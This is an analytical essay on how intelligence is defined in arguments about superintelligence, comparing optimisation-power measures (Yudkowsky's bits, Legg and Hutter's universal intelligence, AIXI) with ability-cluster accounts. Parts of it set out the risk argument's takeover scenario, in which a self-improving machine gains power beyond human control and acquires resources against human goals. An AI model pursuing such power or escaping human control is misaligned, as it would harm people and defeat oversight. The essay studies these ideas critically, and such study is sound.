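# Defining intelligence in arguments about superintelligence: clusters of abilities, optimisation power and the ranking of minds

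## What a definition of intelligence must do in a risk argument

A superintelligence is a mind, usually a hypothetical machine, whose intelligence far exceeds that of humans. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether people could build one and whether it would endanger them. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control, according to a timeline of early ideas about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

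People who make such arguments disagree about what "intelligence" means. Some use the word for optimisation power, the capacity to bring about the outcomes a system prefers. Others use it for an ability cluster, a set of distinct cognitive abilities such as planning, learning, communication and memory. The difference rarely matters in casual talk, but it matters a good deal in an argument with several steps, because the steps place different requirements on the definition.

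### The argument in steps

The standard argument for existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final, runs roughly as follows.

1. People will build machines that exceed human intelligence.
2. Those machines will improve machine intelligence, and each improvement will speed up the next, until a superintelligence exists. This process is the intelligence explosion.
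3. The superintelligence will gain so much power over events that humans cannot control it.
4. Its goals may conflict with ours, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This last claim is the orthogonality thesis.

Writers divide the argument differently. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, combine the first three steps into one premise, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and keep the orthogonality thesis as the other. To explain why goals would clash in practice, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, adds the thesis that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire matter and energy, so a machine could harm people even if that were not its goal. Each of the four steps either uses the word "intelligence" or depends on an earlier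 step that does.

An argument that machines could exceed human intelligence needs a sense of "intelligence" in which a machine can have more of it than a person. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels: AI, at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, or superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He grants that AI+ and AI++ make sense only if intelligence exists and systems can be compared by it, and he provisionally assumes that some measure gives every system a value.

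A ranking is enough to place a machine above every human, but the mouse clause compares the sizes of two gaps, which a ranking does not fix. Suppose a scale gives the mouse 1, the cleverest human 16 and some machine 36. The machine leads the human by 20 and the human leads the mouse by 15, so the machine counts as AI++. If we take the square root of every score, the ranking stays the same but the scores become 1, 4 and 6. The machine now leads the human by only 2, while the human leads the mouse by 3, so the machine no longer qualifies. Without a reason to think one of these scales is the right one, nobody can tell whether the machine is a superintelligence.

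Some versions of the argument require still more of a definition. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* states the hypothesis as the claim that self-improving machines quickly become "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than the average human. That claim is about ratios, which are meaningful only on a scale with a true zero. If the zero point is arbitrary, we can add 100 points to scores of 1 and 100, and a hundredfold lead shrinks to less than double. A commentary on one of Chalmers's talks, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained that even telling AI from AI+ requires a quantitative measure. That seems too strong, since a ranking would be enough to tell those two apart, but the complaint is fair for AI++.

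Self-improvement requires that intelligence bring skill at designing machines and that intelligence be able to grow. Chalmers later formalised the growth requirement as the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes. It holds that, among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Yudkowsky treats the size of that return as the open question. If performance rises only with the logarithm of the work a machine puts into improving itself, the process fizzles out quickly, but if returns hold up, it compounds. Both cases assume that intelligence has an amount, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. An exponential curve would plot intelligence against time, they argue, so if intelligences do not fall into a linear order, whatever is growing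 exponentially is not intelligence.

To get from there to power over events, the argument must link what a mind can work out to what happens in the world. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of Bostrom's version of the argument, credits an early superintelligence with the "cognitive and physical means" to bring the Earth's resources under its control. The physical means do not follow from any claim about cognition alone.

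Finally, the claim about goals requires that intelligence be separable from what a mind wants. If intelligence includes wisdom about what is worth wanting, then a highly intelligent machine devoted to making paperclips is not obviously possible, and anyone who relies on that possibility has to argue for it.

### Two definitions and their gaps

The statistician I. J. Good joined the first two steps in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. He also raised the worry about goals when he wrote that the first such machine would be the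 last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The word "all" includes machine design in the definition, so Good never has to show that a very intelligent machine would be good at it. But this also makes his earlier premise, that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, a much larger claim than it looks, because no machine qualifies until it far surpasses people at machine design along with everything else. Bostrom (2009) reasons the same way in his short essay *Superintelligence* when he writes that a superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than we are.

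Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) retells Good's argument and gives the now familiar definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Cannon). Bostrom calls this definition tentative. Like Good's, it doesn't specify which domains count, which humans the machine has to outperform, or by how much.

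Neither Good nor Bostrom specifies exactly which domains count. Good gives no criterion for an "intellectual" activity, and it is unclear whether calming a frightened child would be one. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions without naming them, and these could be the domains that matter. A machine that was weak only at AI research might fit his definition and never improve itself, and one that was weak only at strategy and persuasion might never gain any power. Good's "all" is too strict if read literally, because some domains leave no room to surpass anybody. For example, nobody can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. In *Superintelligent*, a 2016 wiki entry he edited with others, Yudkowsky therefore accepts "optimal" in place of "strongly superhuman" wherever a task has a ceiling.

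The definitions differ in which humans they compare the machine with. Good's machine has to outdo every individual, however clever. Bostrom's 2014 wording refers only to "humans", while his 2009 essay uses "the best human brains" and another of his formulations, quoted by Wilks (2019), uses "the best current human minds". The expert surveys in the 2014 book define human-level machine intelligence by what "a typical human" can do in most professions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set the bar at the capabilities of "biological humanity as a whole". These are different standards, and the difference matters for the self-improvement step. That step works because a machine that is better than its designers at designing can produce something better than itself, and its designers are neither typical humans nor lone geniuses. If a large laboratory builds the machine, it may outdo any single engineer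 there and still be a worse designer than the laboratory as a whole.

"Far" and "greatly" also have no unit, and Chalmers and Bostrom disagree about whether speed alone counts towards the margin. Chalmers stipulates that a mind that runs faster but is otherwise unchanged is no more intelligent, while Bostrom lists "speed superintelligence" as a type of superintelligence. If a faithful computer copy of an ordinary person's brain ran ten thousand times as fast, Bostrom would class it as a superintelligence and Chalmers would class it as a mind of average human intelligence.

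### Optimisation power and ability clusters

Definitions in terms of optimisation power are based on what a system achieves. Yudkowsky describes optimisation power as the ability to steer the future into possibilities that rank high in a preference ordering. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a chessboard into positions that it labelled as wins, despite Garry Kasparov's efforts to steer the game elsewhere. Natural selection also optimises in this sense, and Deep Blue could only play chess, so Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has to work across many domains and use computation efficiently. He summarises this as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Müller and Cannon quote a similar definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Several authors have expressed the idea mathematically.

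Ability-cluster definitions list what a mind can do. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean a "panoply of cognitive capacities" that includes creativity, social intuition and wisdom as well as book-smarts. In his 2014 book, he describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. On this view, a mind is more intelligent when it is better at the listed abilities. These abilities may not reduce to a single quantity, however, and two people might list different ones.

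The families of definition can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose two rivals want the same town. One is a superb planner who foresees every move but has no money, staff or soldiers. The other plans badly and forgets half of what his officers tell him, but he commands an army and takes the town. If intelligence is the power to bring about preferred outcomes, with no correction for resources, the man with the army is more intelligent. If it is a cluster of abilities such as planning and memory, the planner is more intelligent despite losing the town. Defenders of optimisation power can try to correct for the army, and Yudkowsky's word "efficient" is a step in that direction, although it refers to using less computation rather than fewer soldiers.

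In the risk argument, a newly built machine is in the planner's position. It may think very well, but it owns nothing. The third step is the claim that such a machine will end up in the commander's position. Someone who counts the army as part of intelligence needs almost no further argument for that step, but cannot say that a machine exceeds human intelligence until it already has the equivalent of an army, which makes the first step the harder one to defend.

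### Four tests

Yudkowsky himself warns against expecting too much from definitions. When early scientists asked why fire is hot, he suggests, it was wiser to point at the bright orange stuff coming off the sticks than to define fire as the release of phlogiston, because that definition was part of an answer, and the answer could be wrong. If a machine could build a Dyson sphere (a shell of collectors around a star), it would hardly matter whether anyone called it intelligent. He is right about that machine, but someone arguing about a machine that doesn't exist yet has nothing to point at, and relies on the word "intelligent" to get from one step of the argument to the next. So it seems fair to hold any candidate definition to four tests.

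1. *People can check it without looking at the outcome it is meant to predict.* If "more intelligent than humans" means "able to get its way against humans", then a superintelligence gets its way by the meaning of the words, and nobody has learned anything about machines. Outcomes may still serve as evidence. Deep Blue's record in earlier games is a perfectly good basis for predicting its next one. The trouble comes when the outcome that sets the score is the same outcome that the score is supposed to forecast.

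2. *It applies to people, animals and machines.* The argument draws its evidence from all of them. Bostrom credits humanity's dominance over other species to its brains, and Good (1962), in an earlier sketch of the explosion, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one at the level of a baby, then a "baby Newton". An IQ test gives no score for a lizard. It does give one for a language model, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that some models already beat the human average on such tests without thereby showing human-level general intelligence. In people the puzzles may go along with wider abilities, and that correlation is a fact about one species.

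3. *It supports the comparisons that the argument makes.* "Exceeds human intelligence" takes an order that has both the machine and the humans in it. A superintelligence that stands to us as we stand to mice takes comparable gaps, and "orders of magnitude" takes ratios. A definition that delivers only an order may still be useful, as long as whoever relies on it gives up the claims that need gaps or ratios, or finds another way to state them.

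4. *It keeps one meaning throughout.* Using a word in two senses so that an argument merely seems valid is equivocation. Feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark: each premise is true in some sense of "light", and the conclusion is false. Müller and Cannon bring a charge of this kind against the standard argument. The other three tests would not catch the fault, because a writer could satisfy them at every step by quietly changing definitions, with an ability cluster in mind when predicting that machines will overtake us and optimisation power in mind when predicting what they will do next.

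## Defining intelligence as optimisation power

Anyone who defines intelligence as the power to bring about preferred outcomes needs a way to measure that power. Yudkowsky proposed one in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure requires a ranking of the possible outcomes by the agent's preference and a way to count those outcomes.

### Counting outcomes

The calculation has four steps.

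1. Rank every possible outcome from the agent's point of view.
2. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one.
3. Divide this count by the number of all possible outcomes.
4. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of the result, which gives a score in bits.

Suppose 1,024 outcomes are possible and only 4 are at least as good as the one the agent got. The share is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2 to the power 8, the agent scores 8 bits. Each additional bit halves the share, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40. Yudkowsky remarks that randomly shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

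Because the score is a logarithm, scores on independent problems add up. An agent that hits two one-in-256 targets, at 8 bits each, has hit a combined target of one in 65,536, which is 16 bits. One reader of the post pointed out that a robot that solves a puzzle therefore gets twice the score if somebody hands it the puzzle twice. The total measures how much optimising the robot has done, so we need the score per attempt to measure how good it is.

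A more serious difficulty is that the score depends on how finely we divide the outcomes, even when the agent's act and the world stay the same. Suppose we describe the 1,020 worse outcomes of the original 1,024 in more detail, so that each splits into 16. There are now 16,320 worse outcomes and still 4 good ones, so the good share falls to 4/16,324 and the act scores about 12 bits. If we instead split only the 4 good outcomes into 16 each, 64 of 1,084 outcomes are good enough and the score drops to about 4 bits.

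Recounting the outcomes can't reverse every comparison. If two agents want the same things in the same situation, the one with the better result never scores lower, however we divide up the outcomes. Everything at least as good as the better result is also at least as good as the worse one, so the better result always has the smaller target, and recounting changes only the gap between the scores. But recounting can reverse the order of agents that have different aims or work on different problems. Suppose one agent scores 8 bits on the problem above and another scores 10 on a different problem. If we split each of the first agent's bad outcomes into 16, its score rises to 12 bits and it overtakes the other. A comparison between people and a machine with unfamiliar goals can be reversed in the same way, and the definition so far doesn't specify which count to use.

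The score also depends on which preferences we attribute to the mind. Any particular string of 30 coin flips has about one chance in a billion of coming up, so a mind that wanted exactly the string that did come up would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute preferences to a mind only if doing so shortens our description of events or helps us predict them. Preferences read off the result don't shorten the description, because stating them requires spelling out the whole string.

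### Small targets and hard problems

A small target can be easy to hit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks. The first is to output ten million binary digits such that no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million binary digits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an audio file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though the song takes real work and a few lines of code solve the first task.

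The reply in the discussion was that difficulty depends on the solver. If you could only try random strings and have a black box tell you whether each one passed, the string of identical digits would be much harder to find than a song. One commenter illustrated the point with checkers, for which programmers had recently built a provably perfect player, and argued that measuring effort rather than outcomes leads to an absurd result. If a mechanical solution makes a problem trivial, then playing checkers would take no optimisation, because a program can solve it "as deterministically as water running downhill". Another reader objected that a known solution doesn't show that no optimisation went into producing it, and a later comment called the checkers program the most powerful optimiser possible for the standard starting position, if not the most efficient.

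That seems right about optimisation. It also shows how far optimisation is from the everyday idea of intelligence, in which we give little credit for a trick anyone could see. Yudkowsky accepts this and regards impressiveness as a more complicated quantity, which people should build from optimisation power and facts about which solutions are obvious to humans.

The maximum score also depends on the goal, however capable the agent is, so a low score may just mean that the agent wanted something easy. Another commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The default chance of success is about a half, so the AI can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere to power its checks that the coin is gone.

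### Repairs to the measure

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several attempts to improve on Yudkowsky's definition, replaces counting with probability. It uses a default distribution, which represents our beliefs about what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The score is based on the probability, under this distribution, of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. A score of two bits means that an outcome this good had a one in four chance of happening by default. Yudkowsky had already allowed for such a measure in place of a plain count.

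This deals with the splitting problem. If we divide a bad outcome into 16, the pieces share the probability that the whole had before, and the agent's score doesn't move. We can also score an action before we know how it turns out, by averaging the bits over its possible results:

$$OP(a) = \sum_x p(x \mid a)\, OP(x)$$

Here $OP(x)$ is the score of outcome $x$, and $p(x \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes action $a$. Now an agent that gambles and wins gets credit only in proportion to its chance of winning.

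Other repairs are meant to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent gets the middle one. This looks like a bigger achievement if the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the ranking is the same in both cases. One remedy is to use utilities, numbers that represent how strongly the agent prefers each outcome. However, utilities have no fixed zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of them, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves every choice the same, so it should leave the score the same too.

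One measure in the post counts each utility from the worst outcome upwards, and takes the fraction of the default expected gain that comes from outcomes at least as good as the actual one. This fraction stays the same when the zero and unit of utility change. But it depends on the worst outcome, so adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening can change the score. The researcher John Wentworth's scheme instead translates utilities into probabilities, so that maximising utility is the same as minimising the length of a description. One extra unit of utility then equals exactly one extra bit, so doubling the utilities also doubles any difference in bits. The post concludes that a satisfactory measure has yet to be found.

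One commenter argued that working out the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a good default distribution has to reflect that difference. But to specify one, we must already know what makes tasks easy or hard, which is close to what we wanted to measure. Another commenter worried that nothing an agent did would surprise somebody who knew everything about it, so nothing would count as optimisation. The reply was that we should ask how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. That is a fair reply, but it makes the measure depend entirely on the default distribution again.

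The measure is still useful when we can agree on a default. For a chess program, we can use random legal moves as the default and get a meaningful score. The measure is harder to apply to a machine's effect on the world, because nobody is bound to accept any particular distribution over what would have happened without the machine.

### One score for every environment

Yudkowsky's bits measure success at a single problem. Legg and Hutter (2007), the computer scientists whose informal definition Müller and Cannon quote, wanted one score for performance across all problems. In *Universal Intelligence*, an agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation,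 and the player gets a reward for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one head, but a player who notices that they are biased should switch.

They define the universal intelligence of an agent as follows.

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ (pi) is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
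- $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. "Computable" means that a program could calculate the probabilities.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine.
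- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. An environment of complexity 3 has weight 1/8 and one of complexity 5 has weight 1/32.
- $\sum$ tells us to add up the weighted rewards over all the environments in $E$, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the total.

Without the weights, an agent would have an endless list of scores, one per environment, instead of a single number. This is one reason why some critics call goal-based definitions themselves multidimensional. We can't take a plain average, because equal weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to 1. Nor can we rank agents by which does better everywhere. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. Wherever two agents would act differently, there is an environment that leads both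 to that point, then gives one full reward forever and the other nothing. The formula therefore can't rank any agent above another without the weights.

Legg and Hutter take their weights from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits those four numbers equally well and gives 58 as the fifth. They argue that we regard 10 as the intelligent answer, so a measure of intelligence should on average reward agents that expect simple patterns. Deep Blue scores very low on these weights, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and it can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward scores higher, because it picks up simple regularities in almost any environment.

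*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. That appeal does have a gap, because advice about what to believe when the evidence is inconclusive doesn't settle which successes should count most when we compare two agents. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet performance on those of complexity 100 or less almost completely determines an agent's score. The abilities that worry people in the risk argument, such as running a laboratory or outwitting a government, presumably belong to environments that take long programs to describe, so a machine could be formidable at all of them and gain very little in $\Upsilon$.

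### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so the choice of computer changes complexities by at most a constant. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but in the formula for $\Upsilon$ complexity appears in an exponent, so a few bits can multiply a weight many times over.

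Two agents could do equally well in all but two environments. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B expects the reverse. If the environments have complexities of 3 and 5, they add about 0.116 to A's score and 0.041 to B's, so A is more intelligent. On a reference machine that swaps the complexities, B is more intelligent by the same margin.

Legg and Hutter knew that the order of agents could change in this way. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, and they found the order of their simple example agents fairly stable under natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter showed how severe the problem can become without this restriction. Their example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible expected reward under a given set of weights. AIXI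 is therefore the most intelligent agent possible when measured with its own reference machine.

Changing the weights given to environments can make AIXI look stupid. One can construct an environment in which AIXI's first action brings a reward of 0 for ever, while any other first action brings a reward of 1 for ever. Suppose this environment gets a weight of 0.999, and the remaining 0.001 is spread over all the environments according to the old weights. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new weights meet the formal requirements as well as the old ones did. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

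For any computable policy, Leike and Hutter also construct weights that bring its score as close as you like to the best achievable. They give a large weight to an environment that yields zero reward for ever after any departure from the policy. Under such weights, even a policy of doing nothing can count as almost maximally intelligent.

These proofs show that bad reference machines exist, but Leike and Hutter call the machines they construct unnatural, and an actual test might never use anything like them. However, nobody has a good account of what makes a machine natural. One idea is to admit only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine with a short translation program, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement also doesn't rule out much. One of the constructions makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy for as long as it expects more than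 a thousandth of the maximum reward. At that threshold, the altered machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the opposite direction needs a longer program, because the program has to include the policy, but a simple policy such as "do nothing" adds little length.

So the single scale that Legg and Hutter wanted depends on the choice of reference machine, much as Yudkowsky's measure depends on how outcomes are counted. It is also hard to apply, because no program can calculate $K$ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the definition into a usable test is not straightforward. A tester can run an agent through a sample of randomly generated environments, but still has to pick a reference machine to generate them.

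### Skill, wealth and luck

The commander who took the town owed his success to an army rather than to skill, and other people succeed through luck. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that nothing yet distinguished optimisation power from wealth. Someone replied that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when you buy a phone that engineers designed. That may be true of phones, but buying one doesn't give you the engineers' ability.

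Muehlhauser and Salamon adopt another of Yudkowsky's descriptions, in which intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used. They do so because two agents can have the same optimisation power even though one seems to optimise more intelligently. For example, a safe might have 1,024 settings, only one of which opens it. One burglar tries every setting and takes ten hours, while another listens to the mechanism and takes ten minutes. Both have an optimisation power of 10 bits, but the first achieves 1 bit per hour and the second 60.

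Dividing optimisation power by the resources used correctly identifies the more intelligent of two people who do the same job with the same tools. Other comparisons are harder, because resources include time, money, energy, computation and other people's labour. Dividing by all of them requires exchange rates, such as how many hours of thought a soldier is worth. Without those rates, nobody can say whether the commander was less efficient than the planner he beat.

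Dividing bits by resources also gives awkward results, because bits are logarithmic and resources usually aren't. Suppose an agent draws outcomes at random and keeps the best one. After 1,024 draws it can expect to have found roughly a one-in-1,024 outcome, worth 10 bits. After about a million draws it can expect 20 bits. Its bits per draw have fallen from about 1/100 to about 1/50,000, so by this definition it has become about five hundred times less intelligent just by continuing the same random search.

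Dividing by effort can make the problem of luck worse. A burglar who opens the safe with his first random guess scores 10 bits for a few seconds' work, so he would count as highly intelligent. Averaging over possible results is a better remedy. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring 10 bits and otherwise scores nothing, so its expected score is about 0.01 bits.

Legg and Hutter make the same point with an example. A man lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks you "Yes or No?" about each in turn. He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person is saying yes every time. Unknown to you, he will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence lies in taking the actions most likely to succeed given what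 one knows, whether or not they do succeed.

Giving both agents the same available actions is a neater way to correct for wealth than division. A rich person can do things that a poor person can't, such as buying a house. Similarly, we can compare the planner and the commander by giving each of them the army. But equal actions don't remove every advantage. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. Einstein could type the same password if he knew it, so the two have the same available actions, yet the idiot has far more optimisation power. We can put Einstein ahead by testing them both on many problems where the account doesn't help, but then we have to choose which problems to include, and money helps with a great many problems.

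Legg and Hutter reject adding resource limits to the definition of intelligence, calling the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that any unavoidable limits in reality already affect how well an agent does. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent because they used so much computation. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Legg and Hutter prefer to treat efficiency as a separate quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation.

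Separating optimisation power from efficiency seems wise for the risk argument, because a machine that can outplan every government using a warehouse full of computers is dangerous whether or not it uses them efficiently.

### Search efficiency in living systems

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, use efficiency to measure intelligence in living things. They are responding to a dispute over whether systems much simpler than brains, or without neurons at all, have cognition. They treat an organism as searching a problem space, a set of possible states through which it has to find a way to a goal. Its search efficiency is

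$$\log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{cost of a random walk}}{\text{cost to the organism}}\right)$$

A random walk is a search that takes each step by chance. If it would use a million units of energy on average to reach the goal, and a cell uses a thousand, the ratio is 1,000 and the cell scores 3. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* describes this score as the number of orders of magnitude of work that the organism saves compared with blind search.

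This measure avoids the problem with dividing bits by resources. The agent that draws outcomes at random uses exactly as many resources as random search, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0, however long it runs. The ratio compares two amounts in the same unit, so it doesn't require dividing bits by joules. The measure can apply to a cell or a dog as readily as to a computer.

Like every measure so far, this one depends on a baseline, here a random walk. The resources the walk uses vary with how we map the problem, including which states we allow and how far one step goes. If we add a large region that no sensible organism would enter, the random walker wanders into it and the organism's score goes up. The score also measures how efficiently an agent reaches a given goal, whereas arguments about superintelligence concern agents that can reach goals no other agent can reach with any amount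 of resources. Such an agent might score no higher than one that does something easy with very little waste.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the definition in their 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, which divides the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a web page that accompanies the book, compares this with the way a physicist might define an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside, but all turn non-mechanical energy into motion. On this approach, anything that does the work of predicting and steering counts as intelligent, however it works inside.

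Prediction is easier to score than steering, because we can check a forecast of rain against the next day's weather. Steering has no such common standard. Two excellent drivers may want to go to different towns, so we can judge each only against a destination. AIXI does both in a pure form. It predicts by weighing every computable environment that fits its experience so far, and it steers by choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

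Separating prediction from steering helps with a case that a pure outcome measure handles badly. A commenter on the 2008 post described a vastly intelligent AI that has sensors and a power supply but no way to affect anything. Its optimisation power over the world is nil because it steers nothing, but we can still say that it predicts superbly and has no opportunity to steer. We could then test it in a simulated world to see how it would steer given the chance.

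Yudkowsky and Soares define what kind of thing intelligence is, but their split between prediction and steering doesn't provide a scale. The engine comparison gives no way to rank a mind that predicts brilliantly and steers badly against one that does the opposite.

### Uses of an outcome-based definition

Defining intelligence by outcomes leaves out how a mind works, which is mostly an advantage when the definition is applied to machines. Legg and Hutter treat planning, reasoning and learning as capacities that may produce intelligence, and leave room for others that humans lack. We can ask how well a program does without first settling whether it "really" plans. We can ask the same question about natural selection, or about a company in which no employee understands the whole business.

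Because $\Upsilon$ doesn't depend on an agent's inner workings, a simple program can score almost as high as AIXI by looking up its actions in a table, as Leike and Hutter prove. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet during a fixed number of initial steps. With a big enough table, the program's $\Upsilon$ comes as close to AIXI's as you like. Many people would say that the intelligence belongs to whoever filled in the table. The table would have to be impossibly large, though, and a machine that acted on one would be just as hard to beat as AIXI.

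Because the definition refers to outcomes, it can be used to predict them. Someone playing a much stronger chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could do so would play as well as the program, but can still confidently predict that it will win. Yudkowsky thinks that talk of optimisation is worthwhile exactly when we can predict where a system will end up better than the steps it will take. But the prediction has to be based on earlier results, or critics can object that "intelligence gives power" is true only by definition.

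## Defining intelligence as a cluster of abilities

Anyone who defines intelligence by listing abilities has to explain why several abilities deserve one name. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) offers an explanation in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, replying to critics who think that talk of an intelligence explosion assumes some mysterious essence of intelligence. He thinks such talk only requires intelligence to exist the way ordinary concepts do, as "bundles of useful correlations".

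He starts with an analogy to strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims, such as that Tyson could lift heavier weights, grip harder and beat her at boxing. These claims are nearly always all true or all false, so using one word for them saves time. That may not hold when we compare Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might win the boxing match and the other lift more. The concept of strength isn't precise enough to imply that one of them must be objectively stronger. In the same way, Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles and reading, but there may be no answer to whether he is more intelligent than Beethoven.

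On this account, evidence could show that a concept is worthless. If arm strength, grip strength and winning fights were all unrelated, Alexander thinks people could fairly argue for abandoning the word "strength". Similarly, if skill at arithmetic were unrelated to skill at reading or planning, we could still say who was better at arithmetic, but calling them "more intelligent" would add no information. Alexander thinks that mental abilities do go together, though imperfectly, in people, animals and language models. Still, abilities that go together among people may not do so once we include machines. A forklift truck, for example, lifts more than Tyson but can't box or wrestle.

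Alexander also uses strength to show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, which he distinguishes from showing that one will happen. In his example, a box of steroids has a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and whoever opens it can take the steroids and become stronger still. The example doesn't depend on having a unit of strength, but it does depend on the kind of strength, since someone with huge legs and weak hands couldn't open the box. Likewise, a machine needs the particular abilities used to design machines, and being "intelligent" in general helps only if it comes with those abilities.

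Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, requires more than correlation between abilities. He describes intelligence as a homeostatic property cluster, a term from the philosophy of science for properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species, for example, share anatomy and behaviour because they share ancestry and interbreed. In the case of intelligence, a person whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by directing attention more carefully or relying on long-term knowledge. Reynolds would deny general intelligence to a system that had every ability on the list but lost them when conditions changed slightly. This requirement seems too demanding if the worry is a single dangerous act, but reasonable if it is a machine that carries out a plan over months.

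### Four abilities and how to test them

A short list of abilities for the risk argument might contain planning, learning, communication and memory. Tests of these abilities can't require English or hands if they are to cover animals and machines as well as people. Legg and Hutter's set-up is useful because its observations, rewards and actions can take any form. For example, a rat can press levers for food, and a program can output numbers for points.

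*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines planning as devising a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Its sample question, in English, asks for a fourteen-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. A test without language could use a network of rooms, physical or simulated. The subject explores until it knows where every door leads, and the tester then puts a reward behind a locked door and the key in the opposite direction. A subject that plans fetches the key, while one that always heads towards the reward gets stuck. The tester should place the reward only after the exploration, because otherwise the subject could succeed by repeating a route that had worked before. Planning bears most directly on the step from intelligence to power, since a machine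 that owns nothing would have to acquire money, allies and equipment in a workable order.

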